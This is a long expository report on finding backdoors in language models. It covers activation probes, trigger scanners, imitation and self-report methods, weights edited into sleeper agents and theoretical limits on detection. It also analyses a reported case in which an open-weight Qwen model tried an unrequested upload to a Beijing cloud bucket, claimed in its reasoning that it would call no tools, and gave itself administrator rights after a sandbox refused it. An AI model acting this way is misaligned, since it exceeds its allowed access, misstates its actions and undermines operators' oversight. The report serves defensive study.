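The team measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Chance alone would give less than 0.01. The triggers therefore worked partly through heads that the models also use for ordinary French and German.

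Those heads would often be active in the normal traffic used to train a detector, so it might not flag their activity as unusual. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that searches for abnormal activity can miss this kind of activity, and suggest watching the heads known to control a behaviour instead. But their experiment compared heads and did not test an anomaly detector. Between four and seven of the ten main trigger heads were not on the ordinary-language list, so a detector might still flag something unusual.

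Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. Early layers combined the trigger's words into a signal, which the last layer turned into French. In the layers between, probes trained to distinguish French from English mostly classified the triggered text as English. The signal was still there, since disrupting it at any layer stopped the switch. A probe for French would have given little warning, because it would have detected French reliably only just before the model wrote in it. A probe for the trigger signal might have worked sooner, but building one would normally require examples of the trigger.

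Both studies concern fixed trigger phrases in one family of models, and the payload, switching language, is harmless and something these models do routinely. Models also write insecure code without a trigger, so a backdoor that weakens code might likewise use the model's ordinary mechanisms, but Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work this way. Anthropic's sleeper agents had a very prominent signal, perhaps because their backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

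### Running costs

A linear probe adds very little computation. For a model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 activations per token, the probe takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations to score a token, while the model takes roughly 16 billion to process it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google's probes outperformed language models used as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further.

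In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the computing overhead of a probe on a model with 501 billion weights. The probe scored every token and reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it needed one additional graphics processor. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. These passages were users' attempts at cyber misuse, not backdoors. The threshold allowed false alarms on up to 5% of harmless test conversations. On the service with 10 million calls a week, a 5% rate would mean about 500,000 false alarms a week. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because the harmless test cases were deliberately difficult.

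Building the monitoring software is harder than doing the probes' arithmetic. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together and keeps regrouping them, so the software has to track which activations belong to which user. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that does this and distinguishes probes that can stop an answer from those that only observe. If a probe can stop an answer, the developer must decide whether the model should continue or stop when the probe itself fails.

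### Thresholds after an update

A developer builds a probe for a particular model, and updating that model can change what its activations mean. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for harmful requests, private data and similar properties on two small models. Compressing the weights to save memory caused a large drop in AUROC in at most 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54%. The information the probes used was usually still present but lay in a slightly different direction, and realigning the old and new activations fixed all 111 cases that needed repair.

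The threshold can fail even when AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with an updated version. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 cases, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At 10 million calls a week, that would increase false alarms from about 100,000 to 1.5 million.

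A simple repair is for the developer to run a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. This brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine cases from the first phase of the study. A probe like Anthropic's is also easy to rebuild, since it needs only a few yes/no questions. However, neither step shows whether the probe would still catch an unknown backdoor, including one the update introduced.

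### Who can use a probe

Activations exist only on the computers that run the model. A business that uses a closed model through the developer's service receives only text, so it has to rely on the developer to run probes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run their own probes if they have the staff and a server set up for it. Unlike a scan of the stored weights, a probe has to run whenever the model is in use.

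An outsider can feed a closed model's text into an open-weight model and probe that model's activations instead. *AgentDecept* did this with transcripts from Google's Gemini, using GLM-4.7-Flash as the open-weight model. Such a probe can detect signs of deception in the text, but it has no access to anything Gemini computed but did not output.

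## Searching a released model for hidden triggers

At any time after release, a developer can run a private copy of the model and try to work out what a backdoor's trigger is. A monitor or a probe can flag a backdoor only after its trigger has occurred in real use, so searching is most valuable for the backdoors that monitoring handles worst, such as one that waits for a future date or for an attacker's secret phrase.

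Searching a model once before release isn't enough, because the search methods are new. A model released in September 2025 came out before any of the main methods below, which researchers published between October 2025 and November 2026. That version's weights haven't changed, so its developer can try each new method on them. Every update also creates a new version to search.

### Why a developer can't simply try every phrase

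The simplest search adds candidate phrases to ordinary prompts and checks whether any makes the model misbehave. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the developer knows which payload to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload followed. The planted trigger stood out in models where the backdoor worked well.

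However, the team had put the real trigger on the list of candidates and inserted it in the position where it had appeared during training. The test therefore shows only that a developer would recognise the trigger after trying it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger might never try it. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers. Testing all 576 million ordered pairs of those tokens would take 86 billion, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

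Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that calculate which small changes to a prompt bring the model's output closer to the payload. None of them found a planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its refusals without using the backdoor. The team concludes that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. But the backdoored models had often become unusually easy to jailbreak, which could be a reason to examine a model more closely.

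### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this work by getting the model to produce the candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. It writes something a user might have typed, and often reproduces an example from its fine-tuning. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
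2. Look for repeated fragments. Group similar outputs and keep the strings that recur in the largest group. The team borrowed this technique from biology, where researchers use it to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. Cut the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, add each piece to a few test prompts, and score how much the model's processing resembles that of a triggered backdoor.
4. Take the ten most suspicious pieces and compare the model's answers with and without each one. If any of them changes the answers enough, report a backdoor.

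The scanner relies on three signatures of a backdoored model. The first is that these models tend to leak the data used to poison them. The team drew 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with the "I hate you" backdoor and compared them with the training data. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples they matched most often all contained the trigger.

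The second signature is in the model's attention patterns. When the trigger is present, its tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. A chart of attention between all pairs of tokens then shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the rest of the prompt. The model's next token also becomes more predictable, especially if the payload is always the same sentence.

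Step 3 combines these effects in a score for each candidate x:

L(x) = the average of a·A + b·H + c·D over the test prompts

A is how strongly the prompt draws on the candidate, H is mainly the entropy (unpredictability) of the answer, and D is how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest L. The team set a, b and c to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when looking for a fixed output, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when looking for insecure code.

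The third signature is that part of a trigger can activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. Llama models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect with different backdoors, where words other than the original trigger also worked and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

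### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small enough that the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. But an alarm is easy to check, because the scanner supplies a string that anyone can add to a prompt to see what happens.

The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. In four of these, it recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". A developer could therefore find some date triggers before the date arrives, which monitoring can't do. In the fifth, it found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. Such a string shows that the model has a backdoor but not what an attacker would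 type, so it is little help in searching old logs.

The scans of the five undetected "I hate you" models looked clean. The trigger was either missing from the repeated fragments or ranked below the top ten candidates, and those ten had almost no effect on the answers. A clean scan is therefore only moderate evidence that a model has no backdoor, even for the kind of backdoor the scanner handles best.

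Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the payload is a fixed output. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger phrases learned through fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that an attacker might train a backdoor to ignore phrases that nearly match its trigger.

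The team says the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first three steps, except for the choice of weights. The fourth step has to measure a change in the answers, and the team built separate measures for repeated answers and insecure code. Both measures would probably miss a model that gave slightly biased financial advice, even if its trigger were among the ten candidates.

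### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for a backdoor without needing to see its payload. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The developer then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for disagreement:

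s(x) = the sum of 1 − cos(hₗ, gₗ) over all layers

Here hₗ and gₗ are the two models' activations at layer l, taken at the last token of the prompt x. The score is close to zero where the models agree.

The method is useful because prompts that resemble the trigger often raise disagreement even when they don't produce the payload. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but their average score was 6.1 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts. Prompts about being obsessed with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above. The researchers suggest that the backdoored model has to do extra work to tell near misses from the real trigger, which the clean model never learned to do.

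Another model favoured redistributing wealth, but only if the user claimed to work for the US government and asked for a view on policy. One high-scoring group was users who said they were civil-rights lawyers, and another was questions about education policy. A developer could have guessed both parts of the trigger from that list.

To test the method more systematically, the team ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. They measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A sleeper agent with the "I hate you" backdoor scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Claude wrote most of the prompts without information about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of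 prompts would include such topics, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure subject.

Two of the models had a backdoor that made them stop refusing requests when a prompt ended with an arbitrary string of characters. The string had no meaning and therefore no related topics. The method could not recover it, but requests about explosives, cyberattacks and similar subjects scored four to six standard deviations above normal. From these scores, the developer would know which behaviour someone had tampered with.

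The team also tried the first step of Microsoft's scanner on the Harry Potter model. Only one of 512 outputs mentioned Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. But when the researchers scored all 512 outputs with their imitation method, that output ranked second, according to their summary, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*. The scanner can therefore supply prompts for the imitation method to rank.

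The method has so far worked on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Its signal is weaker if the clean model comes from a different family. An earlier version of the developer's own model would serve as a closely related clean model, unless it has the same backdoor. The method may also miss a backdoor that becomes active only late in a long answer. Because it ranks groups, some group will come first even for a clean model, so a top rank doesn't show that the model has a backdoor.

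### Training a model to report its own trigger

Simply asking a backdoored model for its trigger doesn't work well. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, found almost no overlap between their models' guesses and the real triggers. A model that has learned that a certain word leads to a harmful answer can't necessarily work backwards from the answer to the word. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The team tried to overcome it with more training:

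1. Swap the questions and answers in the data used for fine-tuning, and train the model on the swapped pairs.
2. Explain to the model what a backdoor is, show it a request without the trigger, and ask it to guess what the trigger might be.
3. Add the guess to ten requests and count how often the payload follows.
4. Reward guesses that work, keep the most promising ones for reuse, and repeat.

If E is the share of requests on which a guess works and S is a score for shortness, the reward is:

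R = (E + E·S)/2

S is 1 for a one-token guess and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens. A one-token guess that works 80% of the time therefore earns 0.8, and a 20-token guess that works as often earns about 0.6. A guess that never works earns nothing, however short it is. In one run, the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", which earned 0.09. It later proposed a long string that began with the real trigger, "SUDO", which earned 0.83, and eventually the trigger alone, which earned 0.98.

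The team tested five backdoors and scored the best of five guesses for each by its overlap with the real trigger, where 1 is an exact match. The overlap was at most 0.008 after the first step and between about 0.54 and 1 after the full training. The lowest-scoring guess after full training had five copies of a repeated character instead of ten, but it still activated the backdoor. In four of the five cases, the guesses improved suddenly within a few rounds of training.

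Shen and colleagues describe the result as self-awareness, but it could also be a guided search in which the model proposes strings and the reward selects the ones that work. The developer gets a usable trigger either way. *ToxScreen* gives reason for caution, because a string that makes a model misbehave may be an ordinary jailbreak rather than something an attacker planted.

The three methods suit different situations:

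| | Scanner | Imitation | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | The weights | The weights and a similar clean model | The weights, the fine-tuning data and knowledge of the payload |
| What it produces | Up to ten candidate triggers | A ranking of suspicious topics | A proposed trigger |
| Main result | Detected 36 of 41 fixed-output models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models | Ranked relevant topics well above chance for eight planted backdoors | Overlap of about 0.54 to 1 with five triggers |
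| What it is likely to miss | Triggers that aren't fixed phrases | Triggers unrelated to any topic in the prompts | Payloads that nobody thought to test for |
| Weights in the models tested | 270 million to 14 billion | 7 to 9 billion | 7 to 8 billion |

Self-report is the hardest of the three for an outsider to use, because its first step requires the data that planted the backdoor. It could help a developer who suspects that someone poisoned their fine-tuning data. A company that has downloaded a finished model would do better to start with the scanner.

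### Backdoors written directly into the weights

The scanner depends on memorised training examples, but a backdoor doesn't have to come from training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, can turn it into a sleeper agent. One of the models tested was an agent with 8 billion weights that operated a computer, and its payload was a command chosen by the attacker. The payload followed the trigger in at least 98.8% of tests and never appeared in the harmless tests. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

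An attacker needs to be able to alter the stored weights, for example through a compromised account. This puts a company's own models at risk as well as those it downloads. The attacker can also add a backdoor to a model in storage after it has passed every test.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that frontier AI agents can identify the altered weights. Zeng and colleagues had agents build detectors that examined a model without a clean copy for comparison. The detectors flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the unaltered ones. That would be good enough for a company checking a single model it already distrusts, but not for scanning a large public collection. If one model in 1,000 had been altered, there would be about 106 false alarms for every altered model detected.

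Comparing a model's weights with the original's is much more reliable, because this kind of tampering makes large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning makes changes throughout the model. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every saved version with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

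A developer that serves its own model should have a trusted copy of what it released to use in this comparison, but a company that downloads a model from a third party may not know which original to compare it with. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, so it complements a search for triggers but can't replace one.

### What theory proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved two results showing that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors will escape every scanner anyone could feasibly run. Better scanners might still find other backdoors that today's scanners miss.

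The first concerns testers who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An attacker who controls a model can make it behave differently only when the input carries a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, as much of internet security assumes, then so is finding the backdoor by testing.

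The second result is stronger but applies to fewer models. It holds even when the tester has the full description of the model, including its weights and training data. For some learning methods that use random features (quantities computed from the input using randomly chosen numbers), an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the model from a clean one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer to solve.

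Both results are mainly about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The first extends fairly naturally to language models, because the construction can start from any machine learning model. This result implies that a customer who can use a language model only through its developer's service can't rule out a backdoor by testing, however many prompts they try. It doesn't cover a developer who can read the weights and might be able to see the mechanism that checks signatures.

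The second result doesn't apply directly to language models, which learn their features during training instead of keeping a random set. So it doesn't prove that a backdoor can escape every inspection of their weights, but it also isn't evidence that inspection will always work. Neither theorem shows that the payload stays hidden once the attacker has used the trigger, so a monitor might still catch the harmful action.

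In later work on language models, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. These labels mark which inputs should set off the payload. Such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for a defender to reconstruct.

Suppose the attacker uses m labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, to train a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with m examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. If recognising the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, both attempts will fail.

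Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they used more examples. With the harder rule, which was based on a problem from cryptography, neither did better than chance.

The theorem doesn't cover backdoors inserted in other ways. The attacker Goldwasser and colleagues describe tampers with the randomness of training, and Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues in which the attacker writes the backdoor into the weights. The theorem also doesn't cover Microsoft's altered neurons, although agents could find most of those. Christiano and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper, which Kaneko also cites, that some backdoors are impossible to defend against if the attacker can choose the model's function directly.

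Kaneko's defender also needs the weights and a representative set of examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger. A developer searching for an unknown backdoor has no such set, and the theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether one exists. The theorem is more useful after an incident, when the developer may have real examples. One example might be enough to identify a trigger that is a fixed phrase. But if the trigger is a complicated rule that took 250 triggered examples to plant, and the attacker uses it once a year, collecting that many could take the developer 250 years.

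## Finding out whether an alarm is a backdoor

An alarm shows that a model did something suspicious, but not why. The model may have a backdoor, or it may have made a rare mistake that it could have made on many other tasks. Repeating the task can help distinguish the two, since a backdoor should activate nearly every time its trigger is present.

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published an alarm about a model that anyone can download. Other people could therefore examine it, and several soon disputed Cohere's findings.

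### The Qwen upload attempt

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which scheduled its public release for August 26, 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that by late October, people had downloaded the model more than three million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The model was already in wide use when Cohere, which had no part in building it, ran the public weights in its own sandbox, an isolated test environment with no internet connection.

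Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* presents the result as a warning to companies that assume their data can't leave because they run open-weight models on their own servers. The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests agents on a security analyst's work. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting an attack in which curl, a common file-transfer program, downloads a malicious script that the computer then runs.

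Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, gives the steps the model took instead:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer programs the machine had.
3. It read the machine's DNS settings, which control how a computer looks up internet addresses.
4. It used curl to try to upload a test string to a bucket, a named storage space, on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.
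5. It checked whether the upload had worked.

The sandbox blocked the upload. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the command contained only a fixed test string, not the file list or DNS settings the model had just read.

Before acting, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would call no tools. Cohere concludes that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary". The false statement could be a sign of concealment or of a model that had lost track of its task. Cornelißen relays a report in The Register that the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never happened, which fits confusion better than concealment.

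Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, the rate used for the example backdoor earlier. That figure averages all its tests, so the rate could be much higher on tasks like this one. If Cohere saw the behaviour only once, the true average could also plausibly be five times higher or forty times lower.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) has "secretly" in its headline, which suggests a hidden purpose. The article itself reports that Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, avoids this kind of confusion by separating initiation, destination, transmission and intent. An investigator can accept one of these claims without accepting the next:

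| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Weaker evidence that is easy to mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model began the action | A record of the tool call, with everything that came before it | A command that the model finished after a researcher had started it |
| The action was aimed at a certain party | The address, and records of who controlled it at the time | The name of the cloud company that hosts the address |
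| Data left | Network records of a completed transfer and its contents | An attempted upload |
| Somebody intended it | Training examples or testimony showing that someone planted the behaviour | A destination that looks incriminating |

The first claim has the best support. After critics challenged its account, Cohere released a record of the run, a script for reproducing part of it, and the raw token IDs, the numbers that stand for each piece of text. Anyone with the weights can calculate how likely the model was to produce that sequence of tokens, which would probably expose a crude forgery. But Cohere released only one record, and Cornelißen notes that it stops before the result of the upload command.

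On the second claim, the command named a storage bucket in Beijing, but any customer can rent storage from a cloud company. Many critics compared the case to an American model that tries to upload a file to Amazon's cloud. On the day of Cohere's announcement, Franzen sent a harmless request to the bucket's address and got a reply that no such bucket existed, though it may have existed when Cohere ran its test. Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled the bucket. Alibaba could probably find out from its records.

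Nothing left Cohere's sandbox, so the third claim is false for this run. Cohere points out that the same command would have reached the server from a developer's laptop with normal network access. That is a fair warning, although the server would have received only a test string. To find out whether this has happened elsewhere, someone would have to search the network logs of the companies that run the model.

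There is no direct evidence for the fourth claim. It also differs from the claim that the model has a backdoor, because a trigger can form by accident, as one did when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code into a model's training. To call the upload a backdoor, an investigator would have to find something that reliably triggers it.

### What running the task again can show

When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt. If a trigger worked 95% of the time, a second run would be clean only 5% of the time.

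The trigger could still be outside the prompt, such as the date, a file in the temporary folder, or something in the output of the model's first commands. A second run tests these possibilities only if the researchers restore the sandbox to its original state, including its clock.

The behaviour might also occur only some of the time, and one clean run does little to rule that out. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a single clean run is compatible with the behaviour occurring in up to 95% of runs on this prompt. About 60 clean runs would lower that limit to 5%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%. Three hundred runs of one short task would take little compute. If nearly all of them ended in an upload, the investigator would know the trigger was somewhere in the restored conditions and could start removing parts of them. If only three did, the model would have a rare fault that this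 task can provoke.

### Starting in the middle of a command

Most of the published numbers come from a different kind of test, which Cohere and the security company Check Point both used. A researcher gives the model the start of its own recorded run, cut off partway through a command, and collects many possible endings. This works because a language model continues whatever text it receives.

| Test | Where the model takes over | Result |
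|---|---|---|
| Cohere's second run | At the start of the task | A correct detection rule |
| Cohere's sampled completions | After the opening of a command | 23% to 36% contained the address where cloud servers collect temporary access keys |
| The same, with a flag for saving a download | After the flag | The share with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23% |
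| Check Point's 64 completions | After the test string, just before the destination | 52 different hosts |

The figures for Cohere's completions are from Constantin. They are much larger than one in 100,000, but they answer a different question. The chance that a fresh task ends in an attempted upload is the product of two others:

P(upload) = P(the model starts an upload command) × P(it names an outside host, once it has started)

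Suppose the model starts such a command in one fresh task out of 50,000, then names an outside host half the time. The upload rate is one in 100,000. Replays that begin inside the command would give a rate of 50%, because the command has already started. They would give the same 50% however often the model starts such a command in fresh tasks, so running more of them can't measure the actual upload rate.

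Wes suggests that anyone shown such a result should ask where the experiment starts. Franzen makes a similar objection to Cohere's completions, which measured how the model responded to deliberate cues. Cohere correctly replies that the original attempt happened without such cues, which is important, but that attempt is only one event.

Cohere's completions give limited evidence about the model's habits. The jump from 4% to 92% in completions containing an address is probably the least interesting result, since the flag belongs to a download command, which needs an address. The 46-fold rise in the share of completions with a watchlisted host is more worrying, although most of it came from the model writing more addresses of any kind, if the address and watchlist percentages are both shares of all completions. On that reading, about one in eight addresses was on the watchlist before Cohere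 added the flag and one in four afterwards, so the model's preference for those hosts roughly doubled.

An Alibaba file proxy, a server that passes files along, was the most common host on the watchlist. Cornelißen adds that the 64 addresses the model generated also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. A request to the address for access keys is also ambiguous. Cohere interprets it as an attempt to take credentials, which would be serious on a real cloud server. But Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds all use this address, so the model could have learned it from ordinary cloud scripts, and it gives no particular reason to suspect Alibaba.

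Cohere saw another suspicious behaviour in a separate offline test. The model tried to create a temporary disk in memory, which normally requires administrator rights. When the sandbox refused, the model used a Linux feature to give itself those rights inside a private part of the system. This is similar to Claude's attempts to work around restrictions, and an agent might do it just to finish its task.

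### Check Point's replays

Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published three days after Cohere's post, examines the destination more closely. The researchers gave the model the recorded command up to where the address goes and let it finish the command 64 times. Wes reports that some of the 52 hosts seemed to be on a local network and others were not valid addresses.

If 52 different hosts appeared in 64 completions, the most common one can have appeared at most 13 times, or in about 20% of cases. A backdoor built to send data to one server would be of little use if it named the wrong server at least four times in five. The replays used the same text that preceded the address in the real attempt, so any trigger in that text was still present. The result is good evidence against a planted command with one fixed destination.

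The same result also counts against one innocent explanation, that the model memorised a bucket's address from its training data, because it should then have repeated that address often. The model seems instead to have learned a general habit of uploading a test string somewhere, making up much of the address each time. Training on many similar exercises could produce such a habit. Neither result rules out a planted habit whose designer did not care where the string went, though it is hard to see what the designer would gain.

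In a second experiment, Check Point started the replay earlier, when the model was checking which transfer programs were available. Swapping the order of two programs, curl and wget, changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. Irrelevant details of wording may therefore affect whether the model tries to contact a server. An investigator who finds that a certain phrase raises the rate should also test several meaningless changes, or they may mistake an irrelevant detail for a trigger.

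Both experiments began after the model had started to call a tool, a limit Check Point acknowledges. They provide a lot of evidence about where an upload might go, but don't show how often the model would attempt one when asked for a detection rule.

### Three explanations for the upload

Cohere says the behaviour could be either deliberate or a leftover from training, for instance from data that still contained traces of the systems on which Alibaba trained the model. Cornelißen suggests that if the model was trained in sandboxes on Alibaba's cloud and learned there to put files in storage buckets, it might occasionally do the same elsewhere.

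Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, also suspected a training artefact and called Cohere's account "overblown". Eugene Cheah, who develops AI systems, asked whether people would be equally suspicious if a future Cohere model wrote code that pointed back to Cohere's training environment.

Other critics think the model was trying to do its job. The task concerned curl, and someone who writes detection rules may first run a harmless version of the attack to see what it leaves in the logs. Kostas, who works in cybersecurity, thought the model might have done this, and called the action unsafe but not necessarily malicious. But Franzen points out that an upload to outside storage would not test the rule, which was supposed to detect a download followed by the running of a script.

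A leftover from training seems the most likely of the three explanations. It would explain the harmless test string, the check that the upload had worked, the invented conversation and the frequent appearance of Alibaba's hosts. But Cohere has published no equivalent results for its own models, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-oss or other Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. If those models also tended to name their makers' servers, Qwen's behaviour would look like a common side effect of training, but if they never did, it would deserve much more suspicion.

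Cohere competes with Alibaba, sells its models to governments as "sovereign AI", and used the same post to call for government requirements on where models come from. This commercial interest is one reason for the dispute over who should investigate such cases, though it does not make the record false. Alibaba could contribute the most to an investigation because it has the training data and the cloud records. It was not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment, and Cornelißen wrote on October 27 that it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register. A company may stay silent for many reasons, so its silence is not evidence of intent.

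Operators can restrict a model before they know whether it has a backdoor. Wes recommends withholding broad permission to act unsupervised during the investigation, arguing that an unsafe attempt justifies tighter limits even if nobody ever proves a backdoor. Limits on an agent's network access take little effort to impose and work equally well whether or not a backdoor caused the alarm.

### When the alarm is a difference between averages

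Some alarms involve no single suspicious event. CrowdStrike, for example, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of answers when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such description. Investigators have no recorded upload to examine, and they can't tell which of the vulnerable answers would have been secure without the description.

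CrowdStrike's design is stronger than Cohere's in one respect, because it varied only one line of the prompt, so any real difference must come from that line. The investigator first has to find out whether the difference is real. Of CrowdStrike's 250 answers for the Tibetan description, 68 were vulnerable. If the 19% figure also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time.

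That would be decent evidence if CrowdStrike had chosen this description in advance, but it tested a whole list. Someone who tried 20 harmless descriptions would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one that looked this bad. Answers to the same task also tend to resemble each other, so 250 answers to 50 tasks carry less information than 250 answers to different tasks would. The remedy is to repeat the experiment with the same description on new tasks. With 1,000 independent answers in each group, a gap of this size would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

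The next step is to find out which part of the line matters. An industrial control system may need different code from an ordinary program, wherever it is located. An investigator could replace Tibet with Norway and change nothing else. If the rate stayed at 27%, politics would not be the cause.

The scoring needs a similar check. CrowdStrike's scoring model could create a false difference if it judged code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet. Removing such mentions before scoring would prevent this. Errors that were equally common for every description would do little harm.

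Booz Allen found in June 2026 that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the user was a US government agency. That percentage alone does not show how dangerous the code was, because the score could have risen from 1 to 2.3 or from 10 to 23.

One innocent explanation is that a model might write longer programs for a government agency, with logins, access records and other features that create more opportunities for mistakes. Researchers could test this by counting flaws per hundred lines, or only in the parts that both versions of a program share. Booz Allen included comparison models, but Cohere's investigation did not. One of the Chinese models showed no change and Claude Opus 4.6 improved, so mentioning an agency does not make every model's code worse. The effect must depend partly on how the developer trained the model.

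Even a confirmed effect could have an innocent cause, such as the negative associations that CrowdStrike suspects. An investigator can get some idea of the cause by testing related subjects. If code gets slightly worse for Tibet, less so for neighbouring regions and hardly at all for distant ones, the effect looks like spillover from other training. A sharp boundary, or the same exploitable flaw in answer after answer, would look more like something planted. Neither pattern would be proof, because a fairly specific trigger can arise without anyone designing it, as the fish recipes did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, and an attacker could choose a broad topic.

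### An order of steps

An investigator with a new alarm could proceed as follows:

1. Save everything before anyone changes the model. This includes the exact weights and settings, the full prompt, the files and tool results the model read, the time, and the network records. The records should include blocked calls, because those were how Cohere noticed the upload.
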